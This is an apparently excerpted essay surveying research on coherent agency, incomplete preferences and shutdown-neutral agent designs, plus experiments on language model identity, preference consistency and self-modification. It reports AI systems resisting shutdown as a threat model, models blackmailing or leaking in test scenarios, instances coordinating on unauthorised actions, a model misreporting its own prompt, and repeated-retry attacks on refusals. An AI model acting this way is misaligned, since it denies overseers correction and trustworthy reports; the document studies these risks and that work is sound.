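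| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets according to its beliefs | Beliefs that break the laws of probability lead to a sure loss |
| Cox | Degrees of belief meet certain conditions | Degrees of belief work like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Preferences are complete and transitive | An undominated policy maximises expected utility under some prior |

The first two results do not involve losses. Dutch books do, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest and applies even to whole policies, but it assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options.

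Gustafsson also gives a money-pump argument for completeness, which might fill this gap. But his arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so the whole case depends on that one argument.

A critic replied to Thornley that every theorem has assumptions, and proved a small theorem as an example. If an agent puts a price on every swap, and no dealer can profit by trading it through a series of swaps that ends where it began, its preferences aren't circular. The critic acknowledged that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but said that it rules out only circular preferences, which is weaker than proving transitivity. They agreed about the mathematics but still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake. The critic also thought that anyone who fears advanced AI needs a separate argument that it will have goals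 at all.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function, including the behaviour of an "agent" that does nothing. So we can predict little about what a system will do from its coherence unless we also know what kind of thing it wants.

### An agent with gaps in its preferences

An agent can lack a preference between two options in two ways. Suppose it doesn't mind which of two pots it gets, each holding ten dollar bills. If someone adds a bill to one pot, the agent will prefer that pot, so it was indifferent. Now suppose it prefers neither a Fabergé egg nor its long-lost wedding album to the other. It may still have no preference if someone adds a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with one has incomplete preferences.

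Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus but ranks neither against B. It owns A and knows that a dealer will offer B for A, then A-minus for B. Neither swap goes against its preferences, so it may accept both and end up with the same egg but without the dollar. If it tosses a fair coin whenever it has no preference, this will happen a quarter of the time.

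Thornley's remedy is a rule that the agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. If it has given up A for B, it refuses A-minus and keeps the album. The rule protects it from every money pump of this type. It also never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose B were worse than A, so that the rule forbade B and forced the agent to take some C that it liked even less. C would then be worse than A as well, so an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A.

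The self at the second step refuses A-minus because an earlier self gave up A. Its own preferences give it no reason to refuse, since it ranks A-minus neither above nor below B. It has to remember what the earlier self turned down and treat that choice as binding, much as McClennen's resolute chooser does. Thornley's agent therefore still needs its selves to coordinate, although they don't need a complete ranking to do so. Coordination also demands unusually little of this self, which gives up nothing it prefers, whereas the hyperbolic agent on day 10 and Nesov's tails self must each give up something they want.

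Some philosophers, including Gustafsson, think it is irrational for a preference between two options to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that this hardly matters to someone building an agent, because a machine can make a plan and stick to it even if some philosophers call that irrational.

Yudkowsky objected that if an agent can't compare two goods, he could swap them in whichever direction the money pump required and the agent wouldn't complain. The rule deals with this, since the agent would complain at the second swap. Another reader made a better point, which Thornley accepted, that an agent can avoid dominated strategies only if it has either complete preferences or a combination of foresight, memory and a rule. The same reader thought that an agent with a single gap in its preferences would barely differ from a maximiser. Thornley agreed, but noted that an agent can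 have any number of gaps and may then behave very differently.

He also conceded that someone trying to produce the most powerful agent possible might well get something close to a maximiser. But he denies that an agent which starts out with gaps would later close them to protect itself. If he is right, such an agent can examine its decision rule and see that the rule already prevents the losses, so avoiding them gives it no reason to change the rule. Reflective consistency would then not require a single utility function.

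### Agents that do not mind when they stop

Thornley wants designers to create gaps in an agent's preferences on purpose. An AI system that expects to achieve more by staying switched on has a reason to resist shutdown, and two theorems, from Soares and colleagues in 2015 and Thornley in 2024, suggest that this is hard to avoid. If an agent with complete preferences has no preference between a short life and a long one, the slightest improvement to the long life will make it prefer the long one. The theorems assume completeness, so an agent with a gap between the two lives can avoid their conclusion.

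In Thornley's proposal, a trajectory is a possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. A POST-agent has Preferences Only between Same-length Trajectories. It might prefer a life with more paperclips to an equally long life with fewer, but it has no preference between any two lives of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and has no preference if it picks between them at random.

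Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown at random. Real actions seldom settle how long the agent will run. They only change the odds, and it would be strange for the agent to give something up to change the odds between outcomes it has no preference between. Similarly, if a wheel at an ice-cream shop picks your flavour and you have no favourite, you won't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. In the following example, the agent must give up one paperclip to resist shutdown.

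| Action | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An expected utility maximiser that wants paperclips resists. The POST-agent compares the actions separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown gives 1 instead of 0 if it stops early and 3 instead of 2 if it stops late, so it allows shutdown. When the lengths favour different actions, Thornley argues that it will choose the action X with the highest

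Σ u(X | l),

where l is a length of life and u(X | l) is the utility of X if the agent lives that long. The chance of each length does not appear in the sum. The agent acts roughly as a person might who was certain that nothing they did could affect when they would die.

This protection can fail, for example when successful resistance would show the agent that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips. Resisting would then score 0 + 10, and allowing would score only 1 + 3. Thornley expects such cases to be rare and thinks the agent would put little effort into resisting even then.

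Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested a way to train this trait. Their agents collected coins on a small grid that also contained a button for delaying shutdown. Each agent played the same grid 32 times without remembering its earlier runs. On run i, a coin of value c earned a reward of

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m,

where a is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length. The researchers set λ at 0.9. If there are two lengths and the first two runs were both short, a third short run multiplies the reward by 0.9 and a long one multiplies it by about 1.11. The agent does best if its runs are evenly divided, but no run can find out what the others did. Dai's copies could solve a similar problem because each had a label. These runs have none, so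 the best policy is to choose each length half the time.

On 200 grids they had not seen in training, the agents collected about three quarters of the coin value available for the length they chose. They scored 0.75 and 0.77 on a neutrality measure where 1 means an even split between two lengths. Agents with an ordinary reward collected less for the lengths they chose. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality. In a later version of the paper, Cullen and colleagues let two small language models pay to influence when shutdown happened. Training cut the average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 in one model and from 0.42 to 0.23 in the other. A fully neutral agent would never pay, so the models had only partly learned to be neutral.

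Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that these scores hide a large loss of performance. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100. An agent that chooses each length half the time averages 50.5 coins, when it could have had 100 by always pressing the button. It still gets full marks for usefulness, because it is scored only on how well it does within the length it chose. Thorstad compares the agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be richer if he hasn't paid his taxes. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the loss but accept it for the sake of safety. They say that an agent that reliably chose the long run would be one that preferred longer lives, and so might resist shutdown. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how strongly capable agents would otherwise resist, and Thorstad thinks the existing arguments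 haven't established how strongly an agent would resist when people have urgently asked it to stop.

The trait would also have to be reflectively stable. Thornley's rule removes one reason for the agent to close its gaps, but the agent might still build helpers that lack them. He points out that the agent could easily copy itself exactly, whereas a helper without the trait would need new training and might not share the agent's goals. This argument is untested so far, because the experiments didn't let an agent alter itself or build another.

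### Fair shares and the independence axiom

Incomplete preferences also make the independence axiom harder to satisfy. This axiom requires an agent that prefers X to Y to prefer a chance of X to the same chance of Y when the rest of the lottery is unchanged. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, over a rich enough range of options, an agent with incomplete preferences can't satisfy both independence and another plausible principle, negative dominance. Under negative dominance, an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some prize in the first to some prize in the second.

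Suppose an agent prefers one basket of fruit to another only if the first has more of one fruit and at least as many of the other. It can have one apple and one orange, or toss a coin for three apples or three oranges. The toss gives 1.5 of each fruit on average, so an agent that goes by averages will choose it. But the agent doesn't prefer either prize to the certain basket, because each prize lacks one of the fruits. An agent with gaps like this in its preferences therefore has to give up either the principle of going by averages or the principle of not choosing a gamble when it prefers none of the prizes to what it could have for certain.

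Scott Garrabrant, who led the work on logical induction, rejects the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom for a different reason. As far as he knows, every argument for utility functions assumes that once an agent observes something, it stops caring about the worlds in which it would have observed something else. An updateless agent keeps caring about those worlds, and he thinks reflectively stable agents are updateless.

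A case about fairness illustrates the argument. A parent has one cake and two children, Alice and Bob. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the cake, but would rather toss a coin than pick one. An expected utility maximiser can't have this preference, because it would value the toss at the average of two outcomes it values equally. The usual objection is that the parent will never stop tossing. Even after the coin lands for Bob, another toss looks fairer than giving him the cake, so if each toss cost a penny, the parent would keep paying. But a parent who remembers that Bob won a fair toss can give him the cake. Like Thornley's agent, this parent avoids the loss by letting an earlier choice settle a later one.

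An updateless agent can work in the same way. Each policy gives it a lottery over outcomes, and it needs only to pick its favourite lottery and carry out the policy. Garrabrant considers this consistent enough and doesn't require the agent's ordering of lotteries to satisfy independence. Nesov observed that such an agent makes only one decision, so that decision has no others to be consistent with. In other words, updateless choice guarantees that the selves follow one plan but hardly limits what that plan is. Garrabrant agreed that coherence is an awkward idea to apply here, but didn't take this as a reason to expect intelligent agents to have utility functions. He doesn't expect AI systems that learn from data to be updateless at first, though he thinks that systems able to inspect and rewrite themselves might quickly become so.

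### An agent as a coalition

Richard Ngo draws on Garrabrant's argument in his theory of coalitional agency. He treats an agent as a group of subagents that compete and cooperate, and each subagent may be made up of smaller ones. A subagent is a cluster of beliefs and goals that roughly fit together, such as a worldview or the wish to pick up a cup.

He has two reasons for avoiding a single utility function. The first is that an agent states its goals in concepts that may change as it learns. For example, a medieval believer might want above all for his soul to reach heaven, then learn that there are no souls. He could drop the goal, adapt it, or base his life on ever more elaborate guesses about what he would want if heaven existed. A utility function fixed in the old concepts would commit him to the third option.

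The second reason concerns mergers between agents. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi shows that if several expected utility maximisers form a larger one, then under plausible assumptions its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value every extra cake equally. The merged agent will give all the cakes to whichever of them has more weight. If their weights are equal, it won't care who gets the cakes, so the smallest bribe could sway it. Alice and Bob might want the merged agent to value sharing, but no choice of weights will make it do so.

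One reader replied that this misrepresents what Alice and Bob want. If they value every cake equally, they should be glad to gamble. Suppose each has money for six cakes in a good year and five in a bad one, and exactly one of them has a good year. Alone, each averages 5.5. If they pool their money and buy only for whoever can get cakes more cheaply, that person gets 12 and the other gets none, so each averages 6. If each additional cake matters less to them, maximizing a weighted sum will divide the cakes between them anyway.

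Ngo accepted the arithmetic but said that the deal fails in less ideal conditions. Each party has a reason to misreport the costs, and whoever learns that no more cakes are coming has a reason to back out. He proposes that subagents agree on a procedure in which each does best by being honest, as when one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece. Within one agent, he suggests prediction markets to settle beliefs, auctions to decide which subagent's plan to carry out, and votes to settle values. Such a procedure can produce choices that fit no single utility function.

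Another critic thought that a coalition like this would be unstable, because the subagents might choose a leader at random and let it decide everything. The agent would then be an ordinary maximiser. Ngo answered that choosing a random leader is far from the subagents' best deal. Suppose two subagents share 16 cakes, and each values its share at the square root of the number it gets. If each has an even chance of becoming leader and the leader takes all 16, each subagent's expected value is ½ × √16 = 2. If they split the cakes evenly, each gets √8, or about 2.8. Ngo admitted that coalitions can collapse, as democracies can become dictatorships, but thought that countries that become dictatorships tend to fall behind those that don't. A reader answered that democracies have been dominant only since the eighteenth century, and that AI might end their advantage by replacing human workers.

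Ngo's answer works for the square-root subagents, but not for Alice and Bob as he first described them, because they would average eight cakes each under either a random leader or an equal split. And an agent that maximised the sum of the two square roots would also choose the equal split. Another critic argued more generally that subagents that want the best available deal should merge into an expected utility maximiser, after some coin tosses if necessary. Efficiency alone therefore doesn't favour a coalition over a single maximiser. The better argument for a coalition is that real subagents can't list every outcome in advance or check what the others tell them. Ngo expects coalitions and ideal maximisers to converge as agents approach perfect planning, but thinks that this point lies far beyond human intelligence.

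Ngo thinks a coalition should include past selves. He asks why his future self would keep his commitments if he breaks those of his past self. Later selves can usually keep earlier commitments without giving up much, since they tend to know more and have more resources. He hopes that AI systems will treat people's wishes in the same way. An agent would be consistent enough for Ngo if its selves and subagents kept their bargains with one another while their goals developed. He hasn't shown that they would. Early subagents may have made a commitment out of ignorance, and a later one that would have to give up a lot to keep it will be tempted to break it. Ngo suggests that keeping commitments might be a Schelling fence, but he considers this an open question.

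### Deferring while the settings are provisional

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would require even less consistency at the start. In his response on Arbital's page, he agreed that a self-improving AI won't correct a bad prior or decision theory by itself, but suggested building a system that defers to human judgement instead of trying to get every setting right first. The system would use provisional settings in the meantime and replace its own decision theory if people would endorse a better one on reflection. It fails the usual test of reflective consistency by design.

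Christiano prefers this approach partly because it adds little work. Designers already need a system that defers to people about values, and the same methods should let it defer to them about priors and decision theories. The main objection is that the provisional settings might cause a disaster before anyone replaces them. Christiano hasn't seen a convincing example of this. Blackmail and Pascal's mugging don't seem to him to arise for systems that judge each action by what their users would want, and he thinks designers will need protection against most of the stranger failures anyway.

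Thorstad describes a similar kind of deference, in which an agent treats a request to shut down as evidence that something is wrong. Whether the agent then stops depends heavily on the provisional settings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose continuing to work is worth 10 if all is well and −1,000 if the agent is about to cause a disaster, and the agent gives disaster a probability of 1 in 1,000. Continuing is then worth about 9. Suppose also that people would ask it to stop 90 per cent of the time before a disaster and 1 per cent of the time otherwise. Once they ask, the probability of disaster rises to about 8 per cent and continuing is worth about −73, so the agent stops. If the agent had instead started with a probability of 1 in 100,000, the request would raise it to only about 0.09 per cent, and the agent would carry on because continuing would still be worth about 9.

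The second agent fails because its deference depends on the prior that people were supposed to be able to correct. To avoid this, the system would have to want to follow human judgement even when its own estimates favoured carrying on. Christiano's approach can therefore leave the prior and the decision theory unsettled, but it needs deference itself to be reflectively stable. The system must not decide to stop deferring, or build a successor that doesn't defer, before people have had time to improve the rest of its design.

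## What language models show about identity and stability

Most proposals for getting an agent's present, future and counterfactual selves to act as one rely on a trait that the agent would keep even if it could drop it. Researchers can look for such traits in language models, which can describe themselves and give reasons. A language model is a program that learns to continue text, and companies then train it further to answer as an assistant. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Each conversation starts from the same weights, usually with a system prompt, a text that tells the model who it is and how to behave.

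### Which selves there are to coordinate

The same weights can run thousands of conversations at once, each without access to the others unless someone supplies notes. It isn't obvious whether an AI should count the weights, a single conversation or something else as itself. The post *models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments on this question and distinguishes six possibilities, which have different implications when a company replaces a model with a newer one.

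| The AI identifies with | What this includes | What replacement means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | This conversation only | Little, since the conversation ends anyway |
| Weights | The numbers learned in training | It ends |
| Character | A lasting pattern of values and habits | It survives if the new model has the same pattern |
| Collective | All the instances now running | It ends with the last of them |
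| Lineage | The model family across versions | It grows older |
| Scaffolded system | The model with its memory, tools and social context | One of its parts changes |

An AI that wanted to preserve itself might resist replacement or welcome it, depending on where it draws the boundary of itself. That boundary also affects which selves have to cooperate. If an AI identifies with a single conversation, a note from yesterday's conversation comes from somebody else, and the AI has no special reason to keep the promises made there.

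A chatbot user who gets a refusal can often return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another argument, and the model won't remember the first attempt. Suppose the model judges each request for confidential information on its merits, and a dishonest request fools it 2 per cent of the time. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent. If the model explains its suspicions, later attempts are more likely to work, because the user can go back and prepare an answer to them.

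Refusing all such requests would be safe, but it would also turn away honest users. Suppose one user in ten is dishonest, turning away an honest user does 1 unit of harm, and giving in to a dishonest one does 20. Always refusing then does 0.9 units of harm per user on average. If the model instead judges each request and always helps honest users, the average harm is only 0.1 × 0.02 × 20 = 0.04 when each user gets one attempt. When dishonest users get 100 attempts, it rises to about 0.1 × 0.87 × 20 = 1.7, so always refusing is better.

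Much like Sleeping Beauty, the model can't tell the first attempt from the hundredth, but it can still choose the reply that would do best if it gave that reply every time. This applies to ordinary use too, because the same weights answer everyone who sends a similar message. Each reply is in effect part of a policy, even if the model's reasoning concerns only the person it is talking to.

### Whether models keep the identity they are given

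In the post's first experiment, the researchers gave 15 models from six companies a system prompt that described an identity. They then showed each model seven identity descriptions, in random order and under neutral labels, and asked it to rate switching to each one from −2 to +2.

The description of the model as its weights averaged +0.59, and the description of it as its character averaged +0.58. A description of a professional role scored about zero, and a list of rules for behaviour scored −0.96. A version of the weights description with added contradictions, such as that other instances are both "fully you" and "completely separate", scored lowest, at −1.72. A reworded version of the weights description scored almost exactly the same as the original, which suggests that the models were responding to its meaning.

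A second experiment gave 13 of the models one of the six identities in the table, or a minimal prompt that told the model only its name and that it was an AI assistant. Models given an identity chose to keep it 75 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the identity. Models with the minimal prompt chose to switch 84 per cent of the time, and 11 of the 13 preferred the character identity.

These models behave rather like Gandhi refusing the pill, except that they would defend almost any sensible identity they were given. In Arbital's terms, the boundary of the self looks like a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, so a developer who chooses a bad boundary can't count on the model to correct it. But the models also had leanings of their own. Differences in appeal among the offered identities explained 22 to 55 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, and the identity it already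 had explained 15 to 55 per cent.

The ratings are weak evidence of what a model would do if it could really change itself, because it only had to answer a question and because companies train models in how to talk about themselves. Among Anthropic's Claude models, the older Opus 3 gave its highest rating to a moderately open view of its own nature, while the newer Opus 4.6 preferred real uncertainty. The post's writer suspects that Anthropic's training taught the model to perform much of this uncertainty. If so, that conflicts with Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. The constitution asks Claude to work out its own identity, which a model could hardly do if it had learned to treat every definite answer as unsafe.

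The writer also regrets that newer models avoid identifying with the collective. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was given that identity, it never chose to keep it. The writer thinks an AI that runs many helpers is already a collective, and that AIs that identify with larger groups may be easier to live with. But coordination among copies is not good in itself. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that many instances had coordinated on an action nobody had authorised.

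Another weakness of the first experiment was that it showed the contradictory description alongside the coherent version, which made the contradictions easy to spot. The post *incoherent ai identities can also be stable* describes a follow-up that tested five models without showing both versions of an identity together. The coherent version of each identity still scored higher on average than the contradictory one. But when a contradictory identity was already in the system prompt, the models gave that identity the highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups and the second highest in the other 12.

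This was largely because two of the less capable models, GPT-4o and xAI's Grok 4.3, preferred their own contradictory identity in every set-up. In one trial Grok criticised two other descriptions for contradicting themselves, then gave its own full marks for having no contradictions. Opus 4.6 usually noticed the contradictions in its prompt but sometimes explained them away, either by calling them productive or by deciding that the experimenter had planted them and considering only the rest. The follow-up's author found no case in which it made such excuses for an identity it didn't hold.

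These models can pass the reflective test because they judge their own identity more leniently than the alternatives, whereas a naive Ulysses passes it because he predicts his own behaviour badly. The models' loyalty to their identity might still help their instances coordinate, but it is poor evidence that the identity would survive careful examination.

### Whether the identity guides what a model does

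Researchers can test whether a model's beliefs about itself affect its conduct by training those beliefs into its weights and observing what it does. *What Happens When a Model Thinks It Is AGI?* describes training models on claims that they were artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence or neither, then placing them in invented scenarios where they could blackmail someone, leak information or commit murder. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 did harm more often when they had been taught that they were AGI or superintelligence than when they had been taught that they were neither. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B showed no such effect.

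The comparison is hard to interpret because part of the gap may come from the modest description improving the model's behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, GPT-4.1 did much less harm after learning that description than it did with no extra training. Even so, a self-description can change what some models do, though this doesn't mean that it makes their conduct more consistent.

An AI agent usually consists of a model together with stored memories, tools and a way of looking up documents. Such an agent can describe its identity correctly and still act against it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, explain how. Let g₁ to gₖ be the parts of an identity, such as a role and a set of rules, and consider a stretch of the agent's activity made up of many small steps. The parts *occur* in it if

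for each gᵢ, there is some step at which gᵢ is active.

They are *co-instantiated* if

there is some step at which g₁, …, gₖ are all active.

Perrier and Bennett use "active" to mean present in a way that can affect what the model does next. Suppose the shop's buying agent can hold only one document at a time. It reads its promise to the supplier, then its rule about honesty, then the bank balance. All three occur, and it could answer a question about any of them. But it never holds the promise and the rule together, so it may keep the money.

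Perrier and Bennett use this to define two scores. The first is the share of such stretches in which all the parts occur, and the second is the share in which they are co-instantiated. The second can never be higher than the first. A test that asks an agent about its name, role and rules one by one is closer to measuring the first score, although the second matters more when the agent acts. Giving the agent more documents to look up doesn't necessarily help, because they may introduce competing parts of its identity.

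Their argument shows what can go wrong, but co-instantiation doesn't guarantee good conduct, since a model can ignore a rule in its prompt. The argument also applies mainly to identities that someone has written down. An agent whose training had made it honest might not need an honesty rule in its prompt, which would be a practical advantage of a virtue over a written self-description.

Written identities have another rival in the agent's memory. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, separates five layers of an agent that can change: the original training, the later training in good behaviour, the self-description, the memory and any later changes to the weights. People can easily read and undo a change to the self-description. They can read a memory too, but it is harder to tell how much it affects behaviour. Tallam gives each layer a score for how hard it is to govern,

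g = μc(1 − r) / (o + 0.05),

where μ is how often the layer changes, c how strongly it affects behaviour, r how easily people can reverse a change and o how easily they can observe it. With illustrative values, the self-description scores 0.02, memory 0.61 and later weight changes 0.90.

Tallam then tested the effect of restoring an agent's original self-description. The original told a small OpenAI model to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty, and an edited version told it to be brief and decisive and to give few warnings. While using the edited version, the agent dealt with users who rewarded speed and confidence, and it chose what to remember. Afterward, Tallam restored the original description but kept the memories. A second model scored the agent's answers on five risky tasks, such as approving a suspicious payment.

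| Condition | Decisive style | Fit with current self-description |
|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 3.6 |

The edit had raised the score for decisive style by 5, and 3.4 of that remained after the original description came back. The share that survived was therefore

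(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

Tallam calls this a ratchet, because a change becomes harder to undo once it has affected other layers. But no agent in the experiment kept the original description while meeting the same impatient users, so the restored agent may have been hasty because users had asked it to be, rather than because it once had a different identity. The result does show that a self-description doesn't always override memory. For a shared identity to coordinate an agent's instances, each instance would have to follow it even when its own memories would lead it to act differently.

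### Whether a model's preferences fit together

A model with a firm identity could still make choices that don't fit together. Researchers usually test for coherence by asking a model to choose between many pairs of outcomes. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used some of a model's choices to give each outcome a utility, then used those utilities to predict choices that had been held back. Across seven models and four subjects, including countries and religion, an average of 94.4 per cent of the predictions were right, so a single ranking described the answers well. The paper also concluded that preferences of this kind can fail to work as incentives for behaviour.

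Fitting a ranking to a fixed list of options is also fairly easy. In *Incoherent Values?* (2026), Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar tested whether models' preferences stayed consistent when the options changed slightly. For example, someone who would rather save ten lives than a painting should also prefer saving twenty lives to saving the painting. They took 100 outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. They had models choose between each version and each of the same 30 statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed on an outcome and statement if it chose each better version at least as often as every worse one.

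Three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed between 25 and 54 per cent of these tests when they answered immediately. The test is strict, since a fall from 50 to 48 per cent at one step counts as a failure. But it is also lenient, since a model that always chose the other statement would pass. The largest model did worse than the middle one, so larger models weren't reliably more coherent.

Letting the models reason before they answered raised the pass rate of the smallest from 25.3 to 58.2 per cent, of the middle one from 54.1 to 74.3, and of the largest from 41.3 to 58.6. This is some evidence that reasoning makes a model's choices more consistent. But the models were reasoning about one pair of options at a time, not about how they make decisions in general.

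*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested whether models' inconsistent choices are random slips around a single ranking. If they are, a model that chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 60 per cent of the time should choose A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Seven models broke this pattern much more often than such slips could explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order of the questions fixed. When asked whom a runaway car should kill, one model chose to kill a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured killing the old woman rather than the athlete.

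Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may contain several coherent rankings and that each answer follows one of them. Suppose the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely. Two of the three place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A. The model's most common answers therefore form a cycle even though each ranking is coherent, as can happen when three people with coherent rankings vote.

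A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the answers better than one with a single ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B seemed to have nearly five rankings for the moral dilemmas. Google's Gemma 4 31B seemed to have only one for the dilemmas but about three for judging jokes. Multiple rankings can't be the whole explanation, because the method found just one ranking in 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, and those answers also broke the pattern more than random slips would. The models may sometimes compare different pairs by different standards, such as age for one pair and occupation for another. Chawla and colleagues claim only that the models behave as if they had several rankings, not that such rankings exist inside them.

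If they are right, a model can be money-pumped even though each of its conversations is coherent. Suppose Alex lets a model handle his computer trades, a new conversation decides on each offer, and the three rankings above are equally likely. Alex has C, and a dealer offers him B in exchange for C and $1. Two conversations in three will accept, so the dealer needs 1.5 attempts on average. The dealer can then swap B for A and A for C in the same way, charging $1 each time, which leaves Alex with C again and $3 poorer. A record of earlier trades would protect Alex only if each conversation treated it as binding, even when its own ranking favoured the next swap.

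### What happens when a model reconsiders

Reasoning may make single choices more coherent, but an agent that reasons about its aims might also decide to change them. In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) describe how this could undo a model's good behaviour. They imagine an agent that keeps its aims in a stack, with the most general at the top. An office assistant's stack might have helping its employer within the rules at the top, then writing a sales report, then searching a certain database. If the database is empty, the assistant should step back and look for the figures elsewhere.

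The agent can decide when to step back by asking whether planning again from some point in the stack, with everything it now knows, would change what it does next. Lucassen and colleagues call this the counterfactual priority change criterion. An agent that steps back before the criterion holds wastes time working out the same plan again, while waiting too long means spending time on a plan it will drop. Lucassen and colleagues therefore expect AI systems to follow the criterion more closely as they get better at long tasks.

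But the question also applies to the assistant's highest-level preferences. Suppose the assistant has never examined its aim of staying within the rules, and would give it up if it did. It could work for years without noticing this if it is bad at reconsidering its plans, but if it applies the criterion everywhere, it will examine that aim, drop it and start behaving differently. The danger arises only if the agent steps back whenever doing so would change its priorities and has high-level preferences that it would change after examining them. Gandhi could reconsider as often as he liked, because he would still dislike murder each time.

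Lucassen and colleagues designed a test for each factor and a third for general planning ability. To study stepping back, they gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factorise, and told them to try factorising before using the general formula. They recorded when each model switched methods, and also interrupted its working at intervals to ask whether, on reflection, it should switch. A model that followed the criterion perfectly would say yes at the point where it did switch and no everywhere else. The second test measured how inclined the same two models were to change preferences that formed a cycle. To measure planning, the researchers had four models play a game in which they had to learn which of several options gave the best rewards.

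More capable models showed more of both risk factors. However, two of the tests each compared only an older model with a newer one, which is limited evidence of a trend, and much more capable models have since replaced both. Changing one's method for solving an equation is also very different from abandoning a value. And a model that changes its preferences to remove a cycle may be fixing a fault, as Alex would be if he stopped preferring C to A. The tests show that capable models might reconsider and revise more, but not that they would give up the aims their developers care about.

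More recently, Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, let six models change themselves by rewriting their own system prompts, which started empty. Each model could draft a new prompt, try it out in test conversations, and then adopt it or declare that no further change would help. Stroganov told the models to make themselves happier, make themselves better or do whatever they liked, and ran each combination of model and instruction three times. The table shows how many runs ended with the model deciding to stop. Most of the others ended at a limit of 20 rounds.

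| Model | Free to do anything | Told to become happier | Told to become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

A model that examines its prompt and leaves it unchanged nearly meets the definition of reflective consistency, at least for that part of itself. The Claude models did this in every run, usually within a few rounds. They rejected about 70 per cent of their own drafts, while GPT-4o rejected under 4 per cent. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue for 101 rounds, and the model was still revising its prompt at the end. At one point it described its revision as a remarkable advance, although it had changed little more than headings and adjectives,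 such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded".

Neither pattern shows whether a model would, on reflection, be satisfied with how it makes decisions. GPT-4o kept replacing its prompt, but the new prompts called for nearly the same behavior. The Claude models stopped because they found no evidence that further changes would help, but they were judging their own tests. In one test, a Claude model criticized its prompt for mentioning sycophancy several times, although the word wasn't in it. A model that can misreport its own prompt may also miss a real fault in it. Grok-4 stopped in every run except those in which Stroganov asked it to improve, so the instructions also affect whether a model stops.

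Honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, even in the run of 101 rounds. Stroganov points out that this measures the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. The models also couldn't change their weights, so the same trained system wrote every version of the prompt and judged whether it was an improvement. The values may have lasted because the same weights produced them again each time. If so, the experiment is weak evidence about a model that could retrain itself, because each change to its weights would also change how it judged the next one.
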